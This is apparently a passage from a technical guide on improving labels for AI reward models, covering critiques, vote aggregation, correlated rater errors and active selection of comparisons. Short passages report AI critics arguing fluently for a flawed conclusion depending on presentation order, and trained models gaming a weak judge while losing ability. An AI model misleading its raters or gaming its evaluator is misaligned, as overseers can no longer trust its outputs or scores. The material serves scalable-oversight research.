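The results were less consistent when models wrote the answers and critiques. Wen and colleagues tested two models on mathematics and English questions that were difficult for the human participants. Adding critiques to the models' answers changed human accuracy by +3.1, +1.6, +7.8 and −3.1 points in the four combinations of model and subject. Adding critiques of those critiques changed it by −1.6, −4.7, −3.1 and +7.8 points. One question was worth about 1.6 points, so most of these changes were equivalent to three questions or fewer.

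The teams of people working with CriticGPT provide better evidence that people can check critiques, since they removed some of the bugs CriticGPT had invented. A more direct test would be to plant false critiques among true ones, as with other hints, and compare how often raters accept each. If raters accept 90% of the true critiques and 30% of the false ones, they are adding useful judgement, but if they accept 90% of both, they are only passing on the critic's opinion.

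### When critiques mislead

Models can write a persuasive case for a wrong conclusion. Ebadian and colleagues asked models to choose the sounder of two experiment proposals, showing each pair in both orders. Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of pairs. In one case, a model called excluding failures from a win rate a "red flag", then defended the same exclusion when the order was reversed. A rater who read only the second explanation would have seen a fluent argument for the flawed experiment. When outputs come in pairs, a developer can run the critic in both orders and discard any comment that the critic contradicts in the other order. This won't remove mistakes that the critic makes consistently, and training a critic to convince raters could make its false comments harder to reject.

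Some flaws can't be shown by quoting a single passage. A report's conclusion may not follow from its evidence even if every sentence is true, and a program may fail only because two distant parts make different assumptions. Yang and colleagues found that the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines. Performance was also much worse on two large company projects, where 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. Trębacz and colleagues found that letting a reviewer search the whole project and run code helped it catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms. A critic of a long report similarly needs the sources and the original request, and the rater still has to judge the whole argument.

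A critic may also miss the same flaws as the author. OpenAI's code reviewer and its coding agent, Codex, use the same underlying model. Programmers made changes after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer remains effective on Codex's work. But a flaw that both the author and the reviewer miss produces no comment, so it can't affect either rate. People should therefore still search a random sample of outputs on their own, as they should with critics that check an AI rater's labels.

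A shared critique may also make raters' votes less independent, as candidate answers seemed to. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four scores are too few to show that the critique caused the closer agreement.

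## Combining several labels on the same item

A developer can collect several labels on an item and combine them into one, whether or not raters see hints or critiques. The gain in accuracy depends on how often each rater is right and how often raters make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of majority vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of three raters is right with probability a, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three raters are right or if exactly two are:

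vote accuracy = a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

If three raters are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Five such raters reach about 90%, seven reach 93% and eleven reach 97%. Going from three raters to four does not improve accuracy if the developer breaks ties at random, because the fourth label turns correct majorities into ties as often as it does wrong ones.

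According to the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), if independent raters are each right more than half the time, the accuracy of their majority vote approaches 100% as more raters are added. If each is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the vote less accurate. For example, if five raters are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 32% of the time.

### Why real votes gain less

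In the first wave of the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, voting with about 5.5 labels per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to only 80.6% (the appendix gives 84.7%). In the third wave, voting with about 3.6 labels per sentence raised accuracy from 82.7% to 85.8%. Three raters with 82.7% accuracy would have reached 92% by voting if their errors were independent.

Differences in difficulty can produce a gap of this size. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on 80 easy items and 15% of the time on 20 hard ones, for an average of 75%. A majority vote of five raters is right on 99% of the easy items but only 3% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. More raters can't raise that figure, because most people are wrong about the hard items and each extra label makes the wrong answer look more certain.

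How much voting helps also depends on the format of the question. On the test items used by Shi and colleagues, three-person votes raised accuracy on cultural knowledge from 60.2% to 71.0%. Each cultural question asked for four true-or-false judgements, so it was probably rare for two people who were wrong to give the same answer. When people had to pick which of two replies a user had preferred, individuals were right 47.0% of the time and votes were right 46.1% of the time.

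### The effective number of raters

The correlation between two raters' errors, r, is 0 if they make mistakes independently and 1 if they are always wrong on the same items. If each rater is wrong on 25% of items, both are wrong on about 6% of items when r is 0 and about 12% when r is 0.3.

To see what correlation does to a group, give each rater a score of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and average the scores of n raters. If s² is the variance of one rater's score and every pair of raters has the same correlation, the variance of the average is

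(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For independent raters it would be s² / n. The correlated group therefore carries as much information as a smaller group of independent raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Raters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
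| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Raters' errors can be correlated even when they work separately, as in the example with 80 easy and 20 hard items. There, r is 0.48 because most of the raters' mistakes fall on the 20 hard items. However many raters the developer hires, they count as at most 2.1 independent raters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect in nine AI raters from seven model families. The raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the gold label was the majority answer of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent raters. Their combined vote was right on 72.0% of items, while nine independent raters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed,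 they were wrong 9% of the time.

Across Kohli's three datasets, ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors. People probably share more errors than this suggests, because any mistake that most of the 100 people made became the gold label and so was counted as correct.

Accurate raters can also have highly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models were equivalent to 1.4 independent raters.

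A developer who treats ten labels on each of 100 items as 1,000 independent observations will be too sure of a result, because labels on the same item are correlated. Counting each item once avoids this problem. In one category of test pairs, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether ten AI raters significantly favoured the better answers. In 28% of the samples, the result was significant when every vote counted as a separate observation but not when each pair counted once.

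### Giving better raters more weight

A majority vote treats careful and careless raters alike. If their errors are independent, both answers are equally common and the developer knows each rater's accuracy, the best rule is to give each label a weight of

ln(a / (1 − a))

and choose the answer with the larger total. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.4. It takes six of the less accurate raters to outvote the better one.

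A developer can measure these accuracies on gold items. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without any. They were working on patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may be unavailable. Their method can start from a majority vote:

1. Take the majority answer on each item as its provisional label.
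2. Compare each rater with the provisional labels to estimate how often that rater gives each answer when a given label is true. Estimate how common each label is as well.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label on each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting uncertain items in proportion to their probabilities, until the numbers settle.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out the calculation in step 3. The probability that label k is true is proportional to

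(share of items with label k) × (product, over all raters, of the rate at which each gives the answer they gave when k is true)

Measuring how often a rater gives each label, separately for each true label, captures the rater's tendency to favor one label as well as their overall accuracy. For example, if a rater flags 95% of unsafe outputs but also 30% of safe ones, an "unsafe" label from that rater multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe by only 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3. A "safe" label multiplies the odds that the output is safe by 0.70 / 0.05, or 14.

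Suppose A, B and C label 100 outputs, half of them safe, and each labeler is as accurate on safe outputs as on unsafe ones. All three agree on 39 outputs. A disagrees with the other two on 15, B on 19 and C on 27. If we score each labeler against the majority, A is 85% accurate, B 81% and C 73%. At those rates, A has only a 33% chance of being right when B and C both disagree with A, so we keep the majority label.

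The next rounds change this. A agrees with B on 66 outputs and with C on 58, but B and C agree on only 54, which suggests that A is the most accurate. By the sixth round, the chance that A is right when B and C both disagree with it has passed 50%. The accuracy estimates eventually settle at 90% for A, 70% for B and 60% for C. If errors are independent, the final labels are right on 90% of the outputs, compared with 83% for the majority vote. The developer could have done equally well with A alone, but could not have known that beforehand.

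*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) says that the two-label version needs at least three raters whose answers carry information. It also warns that the procedure may stop at estimates that aren't the best fit, so a developer should try several starting points.

Dawid and Skene's method helps most when some raters are very bad. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of twelve raters, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With three labels per item, the method was right on 88.2% of items and majority vote on 81.2%. With seven labels, the figures were 97.0% and 91.0%. When mediocre raters replaced the two bad ones, the method's advantage shrank to about 3 percentage points.

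### When most raters share an error

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. If most raters share an error, the method can give more weight to the raters who are wrong.

Suppose five raters compare pairs of answers. Three always choose the longer answer, which is the better one in 70% of pairs. The other two read carefully and are each right 90% of the time, independently of length and of each other. The first three always form the majority, so the first round estimates their accuracy at 100%. The careful raters match the majority on only 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of pairs, so their accuracy is estimated at 66%. Further rounds change nothing, because an estimated accuracy of 100% means the majority's labels are never overruled. The final labels are right 70% of the time, but the method gives each a 100% probability of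 being right.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that this weakness can persist however many raters there are, even if each does better than chance. In their example with three raters, the developer knows each rater's accuracy exactly, but a method that assumes independence assigns near certainty to the wrong answer because it counts repetitions of one mistake as separate evidence. Their alternative also estimates which raters tend to agree with each other, and it outperformed the older methods on three sets of real labels from AI raters.

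Methods that account for item difficulty can still produce a wrong label when most raters make the same mistake. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes one such method, GLAD, which gives each rater an ability score and each item an easiness score, and uses their product to predict whether the rater is right. But if nine out of ten people confidently give the same wrong answer, their labels look just like those on an easy item.

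Gold items can resolve this by measuring each rater's accuracy. In the example with longer answers, three raters would be right 70% of the time and two would be right 90%. With weights based on those figures, the two careful raters decide the label whenever they agree, and the other three decide it when they don't. The combined label is right on 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.7 = 93.6% of pairs.

Combining labels can correct an error only if some of the raters don't make it. In Kohli's main test, which combined labels from nine models, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple vote. Weighting the votes using gold labels raised accuracy only to 72.2%, because the models were similar in accuracy and made many of the same mistakes.

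### Votes after a shared hint

Raters who see the same hint can make the same mistake even without communicating. Suppose a model's verdict is right on 60% of items, and raters follow it half the time and otherwise use their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time. Each rater is then right on 65% of items, only slightly below the 70% they would reach unaided. But a majority vote of five such raters is right on only 68% of items, compared with 84% for five unaided raters. With a very large group, the vote always matches the model's verdict, so it is right on 60% of items.

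One of Shi and colleagues' items shows this. A user had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones, and raters chose between two replies. The three unaided raters all picked the reply the user had preferred, while the three who saw Claude Sonnet's candidate answers and the three who saw Gemini's subtasks all picked the other. That choice may still be reasonable, since raters could not see the earlier conversation, but the six matching labels from raters with hints were hardly independent.

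A developer who plans to combine labels by voting should therefore have some raters work without machine help. If every rater needs help, the developer could show them different evidence, but if one model selected all of it, it may still mislead them in the same direction.

### What to add next

When a vote isn't accurate enough, the developer can add another ordinary rater, an expert or a model. Another ordinary rater helps if most raters get the item right and the current mistakes are mainly random. On the 20 hard items in the earlier example, adding more raters of the same kind would make the vote less accurate.

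When an expert reviews an item, the expert's label should replace the others' vote. The expert may know something the others don't, but if the expert's label is counted as one more vote, five people who share a misconception will outvote the expert.

Disagreement among raters is only a rough guide to which items the expert should check. In the same example, five raters disagree on about 44 of the 100 items, and 11 of those are hard. They are unanimously wrong on the other 9 hard items. The expert should therefore also check a random sample of unanimous labels.

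Adding a model to a group of raters is useful if it makes different mistakes from theirs. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet and Gemini together (correlation 0.60) are equivalent to 1.25 independent sources, while either model combined with a three-person vote (correlation 0.41) is equivalent to 1.42. A perfect router, which picks the correct label whenever either source gives it, would be right on 74.9% of the test items with the two models, and on 78.1% to 79.1% with one model and the people. Developers who already have an AI rater's label may therefore gain more from adding people than from adding a second model, and those who have only human labels may gain from adding a model.

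Choosing the second model from a different company may not make its errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open models was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number, a measure of how much independent information the labels hold, from 1.9 to 3.8. It also raised the accuracy of the vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three most accurate models alone reached 93.3%, so the effective number doesn't predict how accurate the vote will be.

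As with routing, a developer can use gold items to compare the opportunity and risk of each option.

### Labels that only rule out an answer

For some questions, no available expert knows the whole answer. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the illness isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such partial labels to measure an AI system's accuracy.

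Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the developer picks one answer at random and asks the specialist in that field whether the answer is correct. A "yes" gives a full label, and a "no" rules out that answer.

If the AI system is right, it never chooses the ruled-out answer. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, and each was equally likely to be the one ruled out. The developer can therefore work back from q, the share of these questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out answer:

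accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers, a system that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% accurate.

A partial label contains less information than a full label, so the developer needs more of them. Matching the precision of one full label takes 1 + (K − 2) / accuracy partial labels, where K is the number of possible answers and accuracy is the system's accuracy. If the system is 70% accurate, that is about 3.9 partial labels with four possible answers and 12.4 with ten. The developer can combine the estimates from partial and full labels, giving more weight to the more precise one.

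The answer to rule out must be chosen at random. If specialists could choose it, they might pick the most obviously wrong answer, which the system would nearly always avoid. Avoiding it 97% of the time would make the system appear 91% accurate. The formula also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. With four possible answers, an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimated accuracy by three points.

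Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial questions, and also used the estimated accuracy as a score to guide an automatic search for better AI agents. The estimate is of the system's average performance, so the right answer to most individual questions remains unknown. To find the right answer to a question with four options, the developer could ask the other specialists too. If three specialists reliably rule out their options, the fourth option must be correct, provided the right answer is on the list.

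## Choosing which comparisons to label when training a reward model

Extra labels for an item make its final label more reliable, but when training a reward model it is often better to label other items instead. Active selection then chooses which comparisons raters judge, based on how much the model is expected to learn from each.

### The procedure

A developer who selects comparisons works in rounds:

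1. The language model writes several responses to each prompt in a small batch.
2. The reward model predicts which response a rater would prefer in every possible pair, and the developer estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. A rater judges the most informative pair for each prompt.
4. The developer updates the reward model with the new choices, and often updates the language model too.
5. The next round begins with new prompts.

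Sixteen responses to one prompt form 120 possible pairs, so a rater who judges one pair sees less than 1% of them. Many of the other pairs aren't worth labeling because the two responses say the same thing in different words.

A single prediction of 50% doesn't show whether more labels would help. Developers therefore often use an ensemble, a group of reward models that start from different random settings and learn from the same labels. The models make similar predictions where the labels have settled a question, but elsewhere their predictions vary because their different starting settings still affect them.

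Training 100 full-sized reward models would cost too much. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model is usually a language model with a small added part, called a head, that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. A developer can instead attach many heads to one shared language model and treat each head as a member of the ensemble.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

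A reward model may give two responses equal chances of being preferred because it was trained on too few comparisons of that kind. More labels reduce this uncertainty, which researchers call epistemic. The chances may also be equal because the responses are equally good or people are evenly divided between them. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more labels only confirm the tie.

Suppose all ten members of an ensemble give poem A a 50% chance of beating poem B. For a pair of legal answers, five members give answer A a 90% chance and five give it 10%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but only the legal answers are worth labeling, because a label would show which half of the ensemble is closer to the truth.

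Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a formula that separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a 50% prediction, 0.47 for a prediction of 90% or 10%, and 0 for a certain prediction. The information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the poems and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the legal answers. The subtracted number is the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew which member was right.

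A selector that uses only the average prediction will gradually send raters a growing share of ties. Suppose 1,000 pairs are real ties, another 1,000 are of a kind the model hasn't seen, and the average prediction for each of them is 50%. About half of the first 1,000 labels go to ties. If the other 500 teach the model to judge the unfamiliar kind, only the remaining 500 ties are still at 50%. The next 500 labels all go to those ties, so raters spend that time on pairs they can't judge.

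Counting the members' votes can cause the same problem. A member that gives response A 51% and a member that gives it 49% vote for different winners, although both predictions are close to a tie. Zhou and Biyik tested this vote-counting rule along with the average-prediction rule and the information-gain formula. They trained their reward models on 60 comparisons of movements by simulated robots and similar agents, with computer-generated labels, and combined each rule with five ways of estimating uncertainty. Only the information-gain formula performed about as well as random selection, or better, with all five.

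The benefit of selection also depended on how uncertainty was estimated. Selecting comparisons with the information-gain formula clearly helped when the estimates came from an ensemble of five separate models, but it did not help when they came from switching off random parts of one model, which takes less computation. Zhou and Biyik's own method did well with either selected or random comparisons, and the difference between the two could have been due to chance.

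The members of an ensemble also share the biases in their labels. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, every member learns to score longer answers higher, so the members agree and the selector is unlikely to choose comparisons that test the effect of length.

### A tenfold saving with simulated choices

Earlier studies reported that selection and related methods could reduce the number of labels by a factor of two to five. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger reduction from experiments at Google DeepMind. They trained a version of the language model Gemma with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Gemma wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and 100 ensemble members predicted the winner of every pair. The selector chose the pair whose predictions had the highest variance. In the example above, the variance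 is 0 for the poems and 0.16 for the legal answers.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The most informative pair of responses was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment". A choice between the last two would show at most a preference about wording.

After fewer than 20,000 choices, the trained model did as well against the original Gemma as a model trained offline on 200,000. But the two training methods differed in more than selection. Asghari and colleagues compared four:

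- Offline training: the original Gemma writes all the responses. The developer trains the reward model on the choices, then uses it to train the language model.
- Periodic training: the developer repeats the whole process after every 25,600 choices, and the newest language model writes the next responses.
- Online training: the developer updates both models after every 64 choices. The selector picks two of the sixteen responses at random.
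- Online training with active selection: the selector picks the pair with the highest variance instead.

Only the last step measures what selection adds, and it also includes a change to the reward model's head that hadn't helped the other methods. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online updating and selection each bring large gains, but they give a figure only for the full combination, so the tenfold saving isn't an estimate of the effect of selection alone.

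In earlier versions of online training, the language model improved for a while and then became much worse. Adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented this. A developer who copied the selection rule without adding the constant might not see the same benefit.

In these experiments, a larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, simulated the human raters. It scored both responses, converted the gap into a probability with the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, and drew the choice at random using that probability. This imitates random error, but not fatigue or differences between raters. The same simulator also judged the finished models, so the experiments show how quickly the method learns the simulator's preferences.

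The paper's 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results and extended both curves to project that 1 million choices with their method would match 1 billion with offline training. The experiments stopped at about 200,000 choices, so the offline projection assumes the curve holds for about 5,000 times as many choices as were tested.

### Random pairs as a strong competitor

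*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage in selecting pairs over choosing them at random. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Model judges, ranging from a small, weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5, supplied the labels. The current version of the model being trained wrote the responses for both the random and the selected pairs.

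The selection rule first chose the prompts to which the model's responses were least predictable. From the responses to these prompts, it then chose the pairs with the largest gap in implicit score, which measures how much more or less likely training has made each response. The rule did not estimate how uncertain the model was about which response a rater would prefer.

For Qwen3-1.7B, one of the four models, selecting pairs had no significant advantage over random sampling with any judge. With a strong reward model as judge, random and selected pairs both produced models that won only 50% to 60% of comparisons with the starting version. With GPT-5-mini as judge, selection did worse than random sampling.

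Selection also made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. That is hard to justify when a model supplies cheap labels, but human labels cost more. If the computing for a cycle with randomly chosen comparisons costs 1% as much as the human labels, and computing costs rise in proportion to time, selection saves money when it cuts the number of cycles by more than 16%. If the computing costs 10% as much, the cut has to be 64%.

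Selection did make training more stable for the weakest model. When Oh and colleagues used random pairs to train Gemma-2B to be harmless, its average score on general ability tests fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some training runs went badly wrong. With selected pairs, the average changed by less than half a point. The stronger models benefited much less.

The study also shows that a high win rate can mislead. With the weakest judge, some models learned to produce responses it preferred and won more than 90% of comparisons, while their scores on general ability tests fell by over 10 points. A developer should therefore test a trained model with something other than the source of its training labels. The same applies when that source is a simulated rater like DeepMind's.

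### Pairs with a large quality gap

Uncertainty isn't the only reason to choose a pair. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested two rules that look for pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote a response each, and a model judge labelled the chosen pair. One of the rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the highest

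priority = estimated score gap + β × (uncertainty about A's score + uncertainty about B's score)

where β sets how much uncertainty counts. The rule therefore favours pairs whose gap is large or could turn out to be. The other rule, DRTS, draws plausible scores from the ensemble and pairs a response that looks good in one draw with a response that looks bad in another.

Melikidze and colleagues used the labelled pairs to train a language model directly, with direct preference optimisation, and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in points out of 100. Differences below 0.8 points for the language model and 2 points for the reward model could be due to chance.

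| Pair selected | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be good | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Large gap (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Large gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Large model against small model, no labels | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large gap did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The paper bases its claim that selection needs as little as one-sixth of the data on this result. Reward models benefited much less. They needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full set, which saves about a third of the labels.

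The rule in the last row always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model, and treats the large model's response as better. It uses no labels, yet it produced the best language model and the worst reward model. Much of the language models' gain from the other large-gap rules may come from the contrast between good and bad responses, rather than from the information in the labels. With two other training methods, the no-label rule did much worse.

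### Tests on human labels

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, tested selection on human choices between chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset. Their rule looks for pairs whose winner is still undecided:

priority = margin of error of the estimated score gap − size of the estimated score gap

Suppose the estimated gap for one pair is 3 points, give or take 2. The true gap is probably between 1 and 5, so the winner is clear and the priority is 2 − 3 = −1. For another pair, the estimate is 0.2 points, give or take 1. Either response could be better, and the priority is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Selecting only for the widest margin of error would favor the first pair, even though a label would be unlikely to change its predicted winner.

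Zhao and Jun kept a small Gemma model fixed and trained only a head that scores responses. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule produced a more accurate head than random selection and four other rules. They then used each head to pick the best of eight responses to new prompts. Two larger reward models gave higher scores to the picks of the head trained with their rule, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

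Zhao and Jun also prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than a rule that only reduces uncertainty. Suppose there are 100 unrelated kinds of pair. In 99 of them one response is clearly better, and in the other the score gap is only 0.1. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the uncertainty rule needs about 100 / 0.1² = 10,000 labels, because it keeps selecting pairs of all 100 kinds. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 100 + 1 / 0.1² = 200.

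Even so, half of those 200 labels go to the near-tie. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, raters choose the better response 73% of the time when the gap is 1 point, and a developer needs about 19 labels for the difference from an even split to exceed two standard errors. When the gap is 0.1 points, raters choose the better response 52.5% of the time, and the developer needs about 1,600 labels. Zhao and Jun's proof requires the model to pick the right winner in every pair. A developer usually doesn't need that, because choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses does little harm. It therefore makes sense to limit how many labels go to any one kind of pair.

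Zhou and Biyik's test on human labels went worse. They trained reward models on crowd workers' choices between movements in the same simulated tasks. None of their five methods predicted these choices well, and selection didn't beat random sampling with any of them. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd workers had different preferences, which the methods couldn't represent because they assume a single rater. However, many raters also contributed to the Anthropic dataset, so having many raters doesn't always prevent selection from helping.

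### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the DeepMind experiments and those of Oh and colleagues comes from their different baselines. DeepMind measured its tenfold saving against offline training, in which the original model wrote every response. Oh and colleagues drew their random pairs from the current model, so their baseline already had much of the benefit of online training. The results conflict only on how much selection adds to online training, which the DeepMind paper doesn't report separately.

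DeltaUCB favours pairs with a large score gap, while Zhao and Jun's rule favours pairs with a small one. Both can make sense because they are used for different kinds of training. A reward model has to learn where people's preferences change, so close comparisons can be useful. Direct preference optimisation trains the model that writes the responses directly on the labelled pairs, so a clear contrast within each pair helps.

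The DeepMind method gets both benefits by training the reward model and the language model in separate stages. The reward model learned from uncertain pairs, and the language model then trained mostly on the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest, which required no more labels. The experiments by Melikidze and colleagues had no such second stage, and the language model learned less well from uncertain pairs than from random ones.

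Oh and colleagues also chose pairs with a large gap, but both responses in each pair came from the same small language model, so even their widest gaps may have been small compared with those among 30 models of very different sizes.

The remaining difference is the source of the labels. A simulator or model judge applies one set of preferences to every pair, without fatigue as the comparisons get harder. With human raters, selection can favor the pairs they judge least accurately. Suppose raters are right on 85% of random pairs and 65% of selected ones. If either response is equally likely to be better, a label carries 0.39 bits of information about which response is better for a random pair, but only 0.07 bits for a selected pair. To make up for this, each correct answer about a selected pair would have to help the model about six times as much.

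A developer can test whether selection helps by splitting an early batch of labels evenly between random and selected comparisons, then training a reward model on each half. Both models need to be tested on new comparisons chosen at random, because selected comparisons are harder than average and accuracy on them is a poor estimate of accuracy in ordinary use.

### A limit on what selection can save

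Disagreement in the labels limits how much even an ideal selection rule can save. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-realizable Case*, and Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved lower bounds for this situation. Suppose the best model the developer could train would still disagree with a share v of the labels. The developer wants a model whose error rate is at most e higher than that, where e is smaller than v. In the worst case, any selection method needs at least on the order of

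v² / e²

labels. Random sampling needs on the order of v / e², so selection reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of roughly

(v / e²) / (v² / e²) = 1 / v

This is a 50-fold saving if the best model disagrees with 2% of the labels, but only 5-fold if it disagrees with 20%.

To see why, imagine that all the disagreement falls on one small group of pairs, where raters are almost evenly divided. A selector can send every label to this group, while random sampling reaches it only occasionally. But within the group, the selector needs as many labels as random sampling does to find out which response raters slightly prefer. As the group grows, random sampling reaches it more often and the selector's advantage shrinks.

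For real preference labels, the limit on the saving may be low. InstructGPT's raters were each right about 84% of the time, assuming their errors were independent. Even a perfect reward model would then disagree with about 16% of their labels, so the saving would be about 6-fold at most. This figure is only a rough guide to scale because the formulas leave out constants.

The limit applies to the hardest cases, and selection can reduce the number of labels needed by more when errors are spread evenly across the items. Preferences are probably closer to the hard case, since people disagree most about responses of nearly equal quality. DeepMind's tenfold reduction doesn't contradict the limit, because the limit compares selected and random labels from the same set of pairs, and offline training used different pairs.

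### Relabelling doubtful items

A developer can have raters recheck doubtful labels instead of labelling new items. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) tested this with image classifiers and a simulated rater who made mistakes. At a moderate error rate, a classifier trained on the most informative images did worse than one trained on random images. Informative images influence what the classifier learns more than other images do, so wrong labels on them do more damage.

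Forhad and Shi therefore set aside part of the labelling budget, 20% in one test, for relabelling. They look for images that lie close to the boundary between two classes or whose labels conflict with those of similar images, since either suggests a wrong label. They relabel any one image at most three times.

In the main experiments, the simulated rater was wrong 30% of the time. By the later rounds on handwritten digits, the method had corrected 39% of the wrong labels, and the classifier was 95% accurate. Relabelling images at random had corrected 11%, and the classifier was 88% accurate. In another test, the rater confused similar digits, such as 7 and 1. After 50 rounds, accuracy was 84.9% with the method and 70.1% when the whole budget went to new images. When the rater was wrong only 10% of the time, carefully choosing which images to relabel made little difference.

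If the new label simply replaces the old one, the benefit depends on how well the developer finds mistakes:

errors removed per relabelled item = share of the chosen items with wrong labels − rater's error rate

Suppose raters are wrong 30% of the time and the developer picks 100 labels to relabel, of which 60 are wrong. Afterwards about 30 are wrong, so relabelling has removed about 30 errors. If the developer picks 100 labels at random instead, about 30 are wrong before and after. Forhad and Shi still saw some gain from random relabelling, which this arithmetic doesn't explain.

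The simulated rater's errors were independent of one another, but real raters also make systematic errors. Developers should therefore send a doubtful comparison to a different rater, and to a specialist if the first rater may have lacked the knowledge to judge it.

Relabelling, like selection, can waste work on ties. A label that conflicts with the reward model's prediction is more likely to be wrong when the model is confident than when it gives one response a 51% chance of being preferred. The developer should therefore relabel the confident conflicts first, though the model may be wrong. If three raters still disagree, the pair is probably close to a tie, and labelling a new comparison is more useful than adding a fourth label.

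## What wrong labels do to the model trained on them

Voting and relabelling remove some wrong labels, and the rest go into training. If the remaining errors are random, the main effect is that the developer needs more labels to train an equally accurate model. Extra labels don't fix systematic errors, because the model learns the raters' mistake and matches it more closely as labels are added.

### The cost of random flips

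Suppose chance reverses a share h of the labels in a set of comparisons. If raters would otherwise prefer answer A with probability p, the recorded labels favour A with probability

(1 − h)p + h(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2h)(p − ½)

A's lead over an even split is (1 − 2h) times as large as before, but the random variation from one label to the next doesn't shrink. Averaging n labels reduces that variation only by a factor of √n, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2h)² times as many labels to see A's lead as clearly as before.

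| Labels flipped | Lead that remains | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 16% | 68% | 2.2 times |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

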